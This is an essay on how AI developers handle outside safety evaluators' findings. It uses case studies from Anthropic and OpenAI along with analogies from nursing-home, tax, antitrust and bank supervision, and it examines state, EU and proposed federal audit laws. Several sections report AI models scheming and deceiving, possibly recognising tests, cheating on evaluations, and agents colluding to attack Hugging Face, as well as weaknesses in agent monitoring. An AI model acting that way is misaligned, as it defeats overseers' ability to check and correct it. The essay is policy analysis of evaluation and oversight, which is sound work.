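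Perceived unfairness may still do harm when a company complies. Makkai and Braithwaite quote the head of an American nursing home trade association, who claimed that owners who resent a fine will pay it out of the budget for food or medical supplies and blame the bureaucrats. He was speaking for the industry, so this may have been partly a warning to regulators. But a developer that considers a finding unfair could similarly fix it by taking engineers away from other safety work.

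Fear of discovery might influence a company more than trust or punishment. *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence* (Braithwaite and Makkai, 1991), an earlier study of the same 410 Australian homes, found some evidence that homes complied more if their managers thought inspectors would detect violations. How likely or severe the managers expected punishment to be made no difference. This fits the Nordic results on media attention, although the homes that complied may simply have had managers who took inspections seriously.

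AI developers could produce better evidence themselves. Evaluators often report many small problems, such as gaps in a monitoring system, and a developer could remove the evaluator's name from a random half of these reports before passing them to its engineers. Suppose the engineers then fixed 70 of 100 problems that came with a trusted evaluator's name and 50 of 100 that came without one. If the name made no difference, a gap that large would occur less than 1% of the time. Such a trial would be inexpensive, but it would show only how trust affects small repairs, because decisions to delay a model are too rare and too different from one another to study this way.

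## What have AI developers done with outside findings so far?

The best evidence about AI developers themselves comes from a few published cases in which outsiders reported a problem and the developer described its response. Most involve METR, and all involve Anthropic or OpenAI.

### Apollo's advice about Claude Opus 4

In spring 2025, Anthropic let Apollo Research test an early version of Claude Opus 4. Apollo found that this version schemed and deceived so often when doing so helped it reach a goal that Apollo advised against deploying it, either publicly or inside the company. Anthropic included this advice in the system card it published with the finished model that May.

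According to the card, Anthropic's own tests had shown similar problems. Anthropic attributed them mostly to the early version's willingness to follow almost any instruction from whoever deployed it, and wrote that later training had largely corrected this. Apollo's published results covered only the early version, so readers relied mainly on Anthropic's tests to judge the finished model.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) provided a partial outside check that autumn. METR had permission to discuss the early version with Apollo. It also asked Anthropic what it had done about a "deceptive AI" persona that had appeared in early versions, and how well that had worked. Anthropic supplied evidence, and METR agreed that the finished model posed little risk of catastrophic sabotage.

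Anthropic seems to have believed Apollo and dealt with the problem, and it published the advice even though it was embarrassing. But it could do so without giving up the release, because the advice concerned a version it was going to replace anyway. The same advice about a finished model, a week before launch, would have been much harder to accept. Anthropic also didn't have to rely much on Apollo's word, since its own staff had seen similar behaviour.

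### How a follow-up question changed Anthropic's answer

In 2025, METR reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that Opus 4 and its successor, Opus 4.1, posed very little risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR received a draft on 20 August and published its review on 28 October.

Early in the process, METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not penalised the model for misaligned reasoning in its chain of thought. A model penalised for writing about cheating may learn to cheat without writing about it, and people who read its reasoning would then miss the problem.

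Anthropic first answered that the amount of such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that it might not have been, and revised parts of its report. It later used the system card for another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to describe publicly how it had addressed the problem.

Anthropic's trust in METR probably mattered little here, because Anthropic's own staff found the evidence. METR contributed by asking a second time. It had less success checking the other answers. METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen what Anthropic had told METR. Anthropic called for volunteers and let METR contact staff privately, but METR completed only one interview before publishing. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, which is reassuring but not strong evidence.

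METR writes that Anthropic addressed many of its points. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor issues and six significant ones, where a significant issue makes a claim meaningfully less certain without changing the report's main conclusion. The published review lists nine minor and three significant issues. Some of the issues in the published review are new, so we can't tell from the totals exactly how many Anthropic resolved.

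Anthropic also disclosed more at METR's suggestion. It had redacted its evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model. In the final version, Anthropic explained that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective computing power, and added some details about how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4.

The main remaining disagreement was about what the alignment tests could show. METR thought that Opus 4 might act on bad motives, or recognise that it was being tested, without writing about it. Anthropic relied heavily on those tests for its claim that the model had no stable dangerous goals.

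In its reply, Anthropic wrote that it largely agreed with METR and with a parallel review by an internal team, but did not endorse every concern. It published the report without waiting for consensus. This was defensible because the models were already in public use, and waiting would only have kept the report from the public for longer.

### The reviews of 2026

Anthropic sent METR a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 11 February 2026. METR asked for clarification on more than two dozen points and shared its draft review on 25 February, and Anthropic returned a revised report on 3 March. An appendix to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) lists the criticisms METR dropped as a result, including two significant issues and six minor ones.

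All eight issues concerned the report's arguments or evidence. For example, METR had objected twice that Anthropic made a claim without explaining its reasoning. Anthropic could resolve such objections by rewriting the document, without changing the model or its safeguards. This is natural when reviewing a document, but it makes the number of resolved issues a poor measure of whether anyone is safer.

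Some private answers were more informative. Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for any that rewarded a model for seeking power, and told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks. Anthropic's staff had then done a basic manual check of those tasks, and METR downgraded its concern from significant to minor.

Anthropic also told METR that one of its experiments, on whether the model could secretly complete a suspicious side task, had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. METR became slightly less worried about that ability and slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained errors nobody had caught.

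METR still had two major objections in 2026. The first was that Anthropic relied on artificial scenarios without analysing in depth whether the model could recognise them as tests. METR had already recommended in 2025 measuring whether models can tell a test from real use. Anthropic may have done some work on this in between, but not enough to satisfy METR. The second objection was that Anthropic relied mainly on a small survey of its employees to show that the model was not too capable.

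That survey was the main subject of METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026). Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer they could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so even if all 16 had chosen it, each could have thought the chance was 45%.

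Five employees initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly said they didn't believe it did. Anthropic thought this person had answered a different question. METR considered the summary inaccurate and wanted the report to count 15 employees and one missing answer.

METR expected Anthropic to correct the sentence, but the METR review doesn't confirm that Anthropic did. METR's larger criticisms were that the survey's title named the danger level it was meant to rule out, and that Anthropic had followed up only with employees whose answers implied more risk. These would be harder to address because they would require a new survey or different evidence.

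METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and on the fact that people had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had largely automated a risky field of science. Evidence from months of use is available only after a release. METR's reviews of the Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 reports also appeared after the models were public, so none of the three reviews could have delayed a launch.

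In August 2026, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to a blogger's guide to the new report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR's doubts supported a higher rating, but Anthropic was also assessing newer models, so the change may have had nothing to do with METR.

Mowshowitz's commentary on the August report, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), also raises the problem of training pressure again, in a section on how much Anthropic had exposed chains of thought to grading. Anthropic had accepted METR's point about Opus 4 ten months earlier, but this evidently did not settle the question for its later work.

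### OpenAI after the Hugging Face report

Any changes OpenAI made because of the Hugging Face report are harder to trace. The investigation excluded OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes, so the report did not give OpenAI a list of repairs that anyone could later check.

OpenAI had also deactivated the main model involved before the report came out on 26 August, and it was expanding its monitoring of agents in July and early August. These precautions can't have been responses to the published report, but the investigators' questions and drafts may have influenced some of what OpenAI did in August.

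The clearest response to a finding came during the investigation, when OpenAI supplied most of the transcripts that the researchers had shown were missing. METR's November agreement to study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run also partly addresses the question of how training contributed, which the August investigation left out. But OpenAI had already promised to host embedded evaluators and was under a lot of public pressure, so the report was at most one reason for the agreement.

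An earlier finding about cheating may not have led to much change in time. On 26 June, METR (2026) published the results of its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup, so often that its estimate of the model's abilities depended heavily on how it counted those attempts. OpenAI's communications and legal team, whose approval was required, approved the post.

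At about the same time, OpenAI was running ExploitGym without checking the agents' transcripts for cheating. Most of those agents ran on a different model, and OpenAI had little time to react, so this is weak evidence that it ignored METR. Still, OpenAI had allowed an unwelcome finding to be published but apparently did not apply its lesson to a test already under way.

### The monitoring pilot

METR and Redwood Research's work at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026 is the best example of a developer accepting adverse findings from embedded evaluators. The two researchers found several weaknesses in the company's internal monitoring of its AI agents. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and published a broad summary on 22 October.

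OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards it had in use. The evaluators wrote that they had not verified the fixes, according to CNA. OpenAI also said publicly that the findings had helped strengthen its safeguards.

OpenAI thus appears to have believed the findings and acted on at least some of them. Its statement doesn't cover any weaknesses outside the production safeguards, though those may have been less urgent. The evaluators examined the system as it was on or before 21 July, while OpenAI was expanding it, so the newer parts could have weaknesses of their own even if every fix succeeded.

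OpenAI allowed publication but could redact sensitive information from the summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose whether it had done so, although they could in some earlier evaluations. According to UA.News' *Evaluators find OpenAI monitoring system vulnerabilities*, they explained that the pilot was not meant to make the monitoring system fully transparent to the public. Withholding details is sensible, since they could help attackers or even the agents themselves, but OpenAI could have let the evaluators say whether it had removed anything important without revealing any weakness. The evaluators expect more openness in future evaluations.

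METR had done a similar exercise at Anthropic earlier in the year. One of its staff spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring and also found new weaknesses, according to METR's list of publications.

### Who checked the changes?

The table also includes two cases from earlier sections, the reviews of OpenAI's method for testing gpt-oss and the British institute's work on GPT-5.5.

| Finding | Who made it | What the developer did, by its own or the evaluator's account | Outside check |
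|---|---|---|---|
| An early Claude Opus 4 deceived too often to deploy | Apollo Research, 2025 | Anthropic corrected the behaviour in later training | Partial: METR saw some evidence |
| The method for testing gpt-oss had gaps | METR and others, 2025 | OpenAI acted on 11 of 22 recommendations | METR read the published paper |
| Some claims about Opus 4 and 4.1 were overconfident | METR, 2025 | Anthropic revised its report | METR reviewed the new version |
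| Some arguments about Opus 4.6 were weak | METR, March 2026 | Anthropic revised its report | METR reviewed the new version and kept two major objections |
| A general method got past GPT-5.5's safeguards | UK AI Security Institute, April 2026 | OpenAI fixed the problem | OpenAI's outside testers confirmed the fix, by its account; the institute couldn't check the final version |
| A summary of a staff survey was inaccurate | METR, May 2026 | METR expected Anthropic to correct it | None when METR published |
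| Agents cheated together and attacked Hugging Face | Wijk and colleagues, August 2026 | OpenAI supplied missing data and later agreed to further study | Fixes were outside the investigation's scope |
| OpenAI's monitoring had weaknesses | METR and Redwood Research, summer 2026 | OpenAI fixed those affecting production safeguards | None by 22 October |

Outsiders confirmed changes to documents most fully, because they could read the new versions. When a developer changed a model or its safeguards, the public mostly had to rely on the developer's statement or on testers the developer had chosen.

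Checking that a weakness has been fixed is often easier than finding it. The researchers who tested OpenAI's monitoring could repeat their attacks on the repaired system, and OpenAI could easily let them do so during the repeat test that METR has preliminarily agreed to run. That test would be more useful if METR could publish how many of the original weaknesses remained, even without describing them.

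### What never reaches the public

These cases are a biased sample, because an evaluator could usually publish only with the developer's permission. Anthropic had a general right to veto both of METR's 2026 reviews discussed here. But it had also let METR say publicly that the reviews were under way, so people might have noticed if neither had appeared.

OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers in November 2025. One excerpt allows a tester to publish only with OpenAI's written approval and treats the tester's own results from an unreleased model as OpenAI's confidential information. Under another, most confidentiality duties end after two years, except those covering trade secrets, so some older findings may still become public.

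Suppose developers act on 50 of 100 findings, and allow publication of 40 of those but only 10 of the rest. Someone who read all the published cases would conclude that developers act on 80% of findings, when the true figure is 50%. Published cases could also understate how often developers act, because journalists are more likely to cover a public quarrel than a routine repair.

Evaluators also give a lot of feedback privately, as in the company reports that preceded METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Outsiders may never learn whether Google or Meta changed something because of its private report or rejected a criticism in it.

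Refusals are therefore the most valuable part of the record, and OpenAI's handling of the gpt-oss reviews is a good example. In its model card, OpenAI lists the recommendations it implemented and, separately, those it did not adopt, so readers know what it refused even if they disagree with its reasons.

### Trust or cost?

Most of the findings that developers acted on were narrow and easy to fix. Engineers can often reproduce a technical flaw and repair it without delaying a launch. The American government experts who found the security holes in ChatGPT Agent at first thought they were useless to attackers, but then built an attack that worked. OpenAI says its work with the American and British institutes led to real security improvements.

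A finding that a model may have learned to behave well only in tests is much harder to accept. It has no quick fix, and taking it seriously might mean months of new experiments or a delayed release. METR raised this objection about Opus 4 and again about Opus 4.6. Anthropic may have been slow to resolve it because it disagreed, because the work was expensive or because nobody yet knows how to do it well.

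The gpt-oss review, in which OpenAI adopted only about half of METR's recommendations, offers a little evidence about trust. OpenAI's general trust in METR can't explain why it adopted some recommendations and not the rest, though it may have trusted METR's judgment more on some subjects than on others.

Urgency seems to have mattered, since OpenAI acted on most of the recommendations that reviewers marked urgent but on only two of the other ten.

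To see how trust affects what a developer does with findings, we would need to compare similar findings that are similarly hard to fix, from evaluators the developer trusts to different degrees. The published cases don't allow that comparison. METR took part in most of them, and a developer that deeply distrusted METR would probably not have let it in.

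## Can findings count when the developer does not trust the evaluator?

A developer that rejects an adverse report may still have to act on it if someone else can compel it to. In the worked example, the wary developer put the chance of a flaw at 13% and went ahead. A regulator with the power to order a delay might start from the same 10% estimate and use the same 25% threshold, but be 90% sure that the evaluator is fair. It would then put the chance of a flaw at 32% and order the delay. The outcome would depend on the regulator's trust in the evaluator instead of the developer's.

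Someone with power over a company can also make it open its files to an evaluator and publish a report, but can't make its engineers believe a finding. Engineers who think a repair is pointless will probably do it badly.

### Trust and power in tax research

*Enforced versus Voluntary Tax Compliance* (Kirchler, Hoelzl and Wahl, 2008) proposes a "slippery slope" framework, in which people pay tax because they trust the authority or because they expect it to catch and punish them. Increasing either trust or the authority's power raises compliance, until there is little left to gain. When both are low, compliance falls towards zero.

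Trust and power can also affect each other. Honest taxpayers may take frequent audits as a sign that the authority thinks they are cheats, or they may be glad that the audits catch real cheats.

Wahl and colleagues tested the framework on 120 people in a laboratory and 127 self-employed taxpayers online. Each read about an invented country whose tax authority was either trustworthy or untrustworthy, and either powerful or weak, then decided how much tax to pay. People paid most when the authority was both trustworthy and powerful. Batrancea and colleagues (2019), in *Trust and power as determinants of tax compliance across 44 nations*, gave similar descriptions to 14,509 people. Trust and power each made people intend to comply more, but each had less effect when the other was high. If the same is true of AI developers, compulsion would raise compliance most among those that trust evaluators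 least.

Real audits can backfire, though. *Do Audits Deter or Provoke Future Noncompliance?* (Beer, Kasper and colleagues, 2020) studied the tax records of self-employed Americans. People reported more income after an audit that raised their tax bill, but less after one that led to no extra tax. Those who reported less may have resented the audit or learned how much an auditor can miss. A superficial compulsory evaluation could likewise show an AI developer how much an evaluator can miss.

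Power alone will probably achieve less with AI developers than with taxpayers. A taxpayer who pays the full amount has complied, whatever her motives, but a developer that has to make a model safer must use its own judgment about how, so it can comply half-heartedly without anyone noticing.

### Apple and its court-appointed monitor

In July 2013, Denise Cote, a federal judge in Manhattan, found that Apple had conspired with publishers to raise e-book prices. She ordered Apple to improve its antitrust policies and training. In October she appointed Michael Bromwich, a former inspector general of the Justice Department, to monitor those improvements for two years at Apple's expense.

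Apple objected almost immediately. Bromwich charged $1,100 an hour and billed about $138,000 for his first two weeks. He also asked to interview top executives and directors before Apple had finished writing its new policies, and Apple accused him of conducting an investigation without limits. Bromwich replied in a sworn statement that no organisation he had monitored had ever dictated whom he could interview. The government used the statement against Apple in court, and Apple argued that the statement proved he was biased.

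In January 2014, Cote refused to suspend the monitoring or remove Bromwich. In February, an appeals court let Bromwich continue, after recording the government's agreement to a narrow reading of his job. He could assess whether Apple's compliance programme was adequate and whether staff knew about it, but he could not investigate whether they were obeying the law. In May 2015, the appeals court upheld Cote's refusal to remove Bromwich, although it criticised Bromwich for supplying the statement.

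That October, the Justice Department recommended ending the monitoring on schedule. It told the court that Apple now had meaningful antitrust policies and training, which it had lacked at the time of the conspiracy, but that its relationship with the monitor had been difficult. Cote agreed to end the monitoring.

A monitor can therefore achieve something at a company that openly distrusts him, if a court keeps him there. The distrust still took up months of the monitor's time. Apple's challenge also led to the narrow reading of his job, so his reports are evidence that Apple built a better programme but not that its employees behaved better.

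Apple could also act on its distrust without shutting the monitor out. It complained to judges who could limit what he did, and it partly succeeded. AI developers and their evaluators have no comparable referee. For example, Transluce's appeals against OpenAI's decisions end with a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, the day after customers withdrew more than $40 billion. The Federal Reserve, which supervised the bank, published a review of its own work that April. The Fed blamed the bank's managers first, but also concluded that its supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses and, when they found problems, had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

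The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. Supervisors had noticed weaknesses in how it managed interest-rate risk in three yearly examinations in a row, but didn't issue a formal finding until November 2022. They planned to lower the bank's rating for this risk, but it failed before they did. They also spent more than seven months preparing an agreement that would have committed the bank to fixing problems. Meanwhile, the bank changed the assumptions in its risk models, which made the risk look smaller.

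The supervisors had legal authority over the bank and a right to see its records. But staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion. If supervisors have to be nearly certain before they act, they can do little about a problem that is getting worse, even with legal authority.

The case suggests that a law giving evaluators access to AI developers should also set deadlines for repairs and consequences for missing them. But it doesn't show that faster action would have saved the bank, since the reviewers, unlike the supervisors, knew which risk had turned out to be fatal.

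### What the law requires of AI developers

As of early December 2026, the United States has no comprehensive federal law on advanced AI, and the White House accord is voluntary. Several states have passed laws, and the European Union has a code of practice.

| Measure | Who picks the evaluator | Who sees the report | Must the developer respond? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (from 1 January 2027) | News accounts don't specify | News accounts don't specify | News accounts don't specify |
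| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (signed September 2026) | The company, if it wants an audit | The company that ordered the audit | No audit is compulsory, but reports must cover remedies |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | No outside audit required | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | The developer | The EU's AI Office gets available reports | Not to the evaluator, but the Commission can demand information and changes |
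| Federal FRONTIER Act (bill, as introduced) | The developer, from licensed organisations | Government and developer at once, the public with redactions | Yes, within 14 days |

Illinois goes furthest of the three states. Its law follows earlier California and New York measures (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*), but it also requires independent third parties to audit developers' safety practices every year (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). Developers must also report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours and protect employees who raise safety concerns (Fox 32 Chicago, *New Illinois laws in 2027*).

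California instead regulates the auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that, from 2029, anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with state law must register. Auditors may not review their own earlier work, or assign anyone to audit something that person was responsible for at the company within the past year. A stricter, voluntary tier gives government credentials to "independent verification organizations". A company doesn't have to hire any of them, although an audit may reduce its legal liability if its AI causes harm.

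In CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said that industry can't "simply grade its own homework". But a developer in California can still rely on its own assessment until another law requires an audit. Governor Gavin Newsom issued an order on 18 September that brought some deadlines forward by about a year. Mondaq reports that the order also raises the possibility of placing verifiers inside the leading AI companies.

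New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. They have to describe how they use outside assessors, but they don't have to let one audit them.

The European code is voluntary, but signing it is a recognised way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to use qualified outside evaluators for their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they searched for an evaluator without finding one. The Act gives the European Commission more power than the code does, since the Commission can appoint its own experts to evaluate a model and can fine a developer that refuses access.

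### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed scheme is in the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verifier for continuous assessment. The verifier could demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems, including for models that the developer uses only internally. A finding would then go through these steps:

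- At least every six months, the verifier sends a report to the government and the developer at the same time.
- Within 14 days, the developer tells the verifier in writing what it has done or will do about the recommended repairs.
- Within another seven days, the verifier gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
- Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the government the main findings and the verifier's opinion, and publishes a redacted version of the report.

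The government would see an adverse report at least as soon as the developer did, so the developer couldn't privately negotiate to have it dropped first. If federal officials or a participating state's attorney general thought a redaction was too broad, they could ask a Commerce Department official to compare the redacted report with the original. The government could also order another assessment to reproduce a finding or check a repair.

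The bill requires a developer to answer a recommendation, but its verification rules set no penalty for answering "no". If a verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary can suspend the model's development or use. Silicon Valley Bank's problems took years to become an emergency. If a flaw in a model grew as slowly, the developer might be able to refuse to fix it without facing a penalty or suspension, unless later regulations make some repairs compulsory.

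Under the bill, a verifier could also lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately controlled, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate repair. This increases *R*, the amount an evaluator would lose by hiding a finding. But it gives verifiers a reason to list every conceivable problem, and a developer that knows this will discount their warnings.

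The bill was still in committee without a vote in early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and it lapses when the current Congress ends in January. Trahan published a summary of a new version on 19 November but had not released the full text by late November. The original would have blocked new state rules on audits, whereas the new version would override only weaker ones, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. The new version would also add audits of AI systems that help build their successors, and Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

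Democrats will control both houses from January, but President Trump can veto their bills. The law firm Crowell & Moring therefore considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

A competing bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order AI systems slowed or shut down, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But it covers only systems that companies offer to others, and it excludes incidents during structured tests. As Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out, the Hugging Face attack began during a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill would not have helped.

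### Would a mandate make evaluators tougher?

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, argued in September 2026 that the American government should give private evaluators a mandate to investigate incidents and continuously monitor AI companies. He praised the FRONTIER Act as "actually worth going for", as quoted by Capitol Releases, but doubts that Congress will act in time. He therefore suggests starting with phone calls from the White House, which developers probably wouldn't dare ignore. He calls this way of governing "objectionable" but thinks it is the only one available.

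He prefers private evaluators partly because they already get on with the developers' staff. If government officials joined a company's Slack channel, he writes, "the channel would go quiet." He admits that the same familiarity makes evaluators less willing to confront their hosts, but he expects this to change once the government requires evaluation, because evaluators will no longer need the companies' permission.

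The first claim is plausible but overstated. Officials from the American and British institutes have worked closely with staff at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and found serious flaws in their safeguards. Technical skill may therefore matter more to engineers than who pays an evaluator's salary. It may also matter that these officials, like METR, were there by invitation and couldn't punish anyone. If staff speak freely because what they say has few consequences, they may become more careful once evaluators have what Leicht wants, "a direct line to the agencies". He seems to accept this, since he expects evaluators to give up some familiarity as they gain authority. Legal protection for employees who raise concerns, as in Illinois, might help some of them keep speaking freely.

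His second claim depends on exactly what the government requires. The law required audits of Gujarat's polluting plants and of Enron, but that did not keep the auditors honest. A mandate ensures that someone will evaluate the developer, but an evaluator can still lose the job to a more agreeable competitor. The FRONTIER Act as introduced has this weakness, though its licensing rules and the threat of losing a licence would reduce it.

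Under Leicht's plan, the White House could name the evaluator, so the developer couldn't replace one it disliked. But the evaluator would then depend on the White House's goodwill, and an administration that wanted AI companies to move fast might prefer reassuring reports. Leicht acknowledges that evaluators would need oversight and calls this an open problem. Assigning evaluators by lot and paying them from a common fund would make them less dependent on either side.

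### Agreeing on the claims and the evaluator beforehand

Some procedures reduce how much a developer and an evaluator have to trust each other, and most don't need a new law. For example, before Apollo Research began its assessment, it agreed with OpenAI on which claims to assess. This makes it harder for OpenAI to respond to a bad result by saying it never claimed otherwise.

A developer could go further by recording what result would refute each claim and what it would do in that case. If, before the evaluation, it also gave a third party its threshold for a delay, it couldn't quietly raise that threshold after a bad result.

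Barnett and Thiergart argue in *Declare and Justify* (2024) that regulators should also make developers state and justify the assumptions behind their tests, for example that the tests drew out everything a model can do. They think many of these assumptions can't currently be justified well. If developers stated these assumptions, a developer and an evaluator who disagree about a result could at least identify which assumption they disagree about.

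Precise claims may lead evaluators to look only for what the claims describe. Nobody had asked the Hugging Face investigators to look for faked commands in transcripts. An agreement could reserve perhaps a fifth of the evaluators' time for questions that come up during the work.

The two sides can also choose the evaluator together before there are any results to dispute. In labour disputes, the parties often choose an arbitrator through a "strike" procedure, in which each party crosses names off a list until one is left. A developer and a public body could do the same with a list of five evaluators, striking two each. Neither side would end up with the evaluator it trusted least. If the developer later called the chosen evaluator hostile, people could reasonably ask why it hadn't struck that name.

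The obstacle is finding five evaluators for the list. Leicht considers METR the closest to being able to do the whole job, with Apollo catching up and most others covering only parts of it. If the list had only two or three names, a developer could use its strikes to remove the only evaluator it feared.

### Handling disputes and checking repairs

A right of reply lets a developer contest a finding without suppressing it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits American federal agencies, sends them its drafts for comment and normally prints their responses in the final report. AI developers already reply informally, as Anthropic did to METR's 2025 review. A formal reply, published with the report, would let readers compare the developer's specific objections with the evidence. It might also help get problems fixed, since nursing homes improved more when their directors felt that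 inspectors had listened. The FRONTIER Act as introduced requires a written response, but doesn't require the developer to publish it.

If the two sides still disagree, a second evaluator can help a lot. Suppose the wary developer, who now sees a 13% chance that the flaw is real, asks another evaluator and is 90% sure that this one is fair. If this evaluator also reports the flaw, the developer's estimate rises to 38%, which is enough for it to delay. A clean report lowers the estimate to 3%. These figures assume that the two evaluators make mistakes independently. If they run the same faulty test, the second report adds almost nothing.

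It also matters who can ask for the second opinion. Suppose both evaluators are fair and each detects 80% of flaws. If the developer appeals every adverse report, and a finding stands only if both evaluators report it, only 64% of flaws lead to a finding that stands. False alarms fall from 10% to 1%, so appeals protect the developer, but they leave the public exposed to more missed flaws. To balance this, the first evaluator or a public body could send a random sample of clean reports for a second look.

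Checking repairs requires the least trust, because an evaluator can often repeat the original attack while the developer watches. Such checks would fill the largest gap in the record of OpenAI and Anthropic, where outsiders rarely confirmed that a safeguard had improved. The verifier's opinion in the FRONTIER Act would only partly fill this gap, because a verifier has only seven days and may be judging repairs that the developer only plans to make. The government's power to order a later assessment is therefore important, provided it is used.

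Silicon Valley Bank's customers didn't know that 31 findings were still open. If an embedded evaluator regularly published how many of its findings were still open, people outside the company could notice a growing backlog while there was still time to ask about it.
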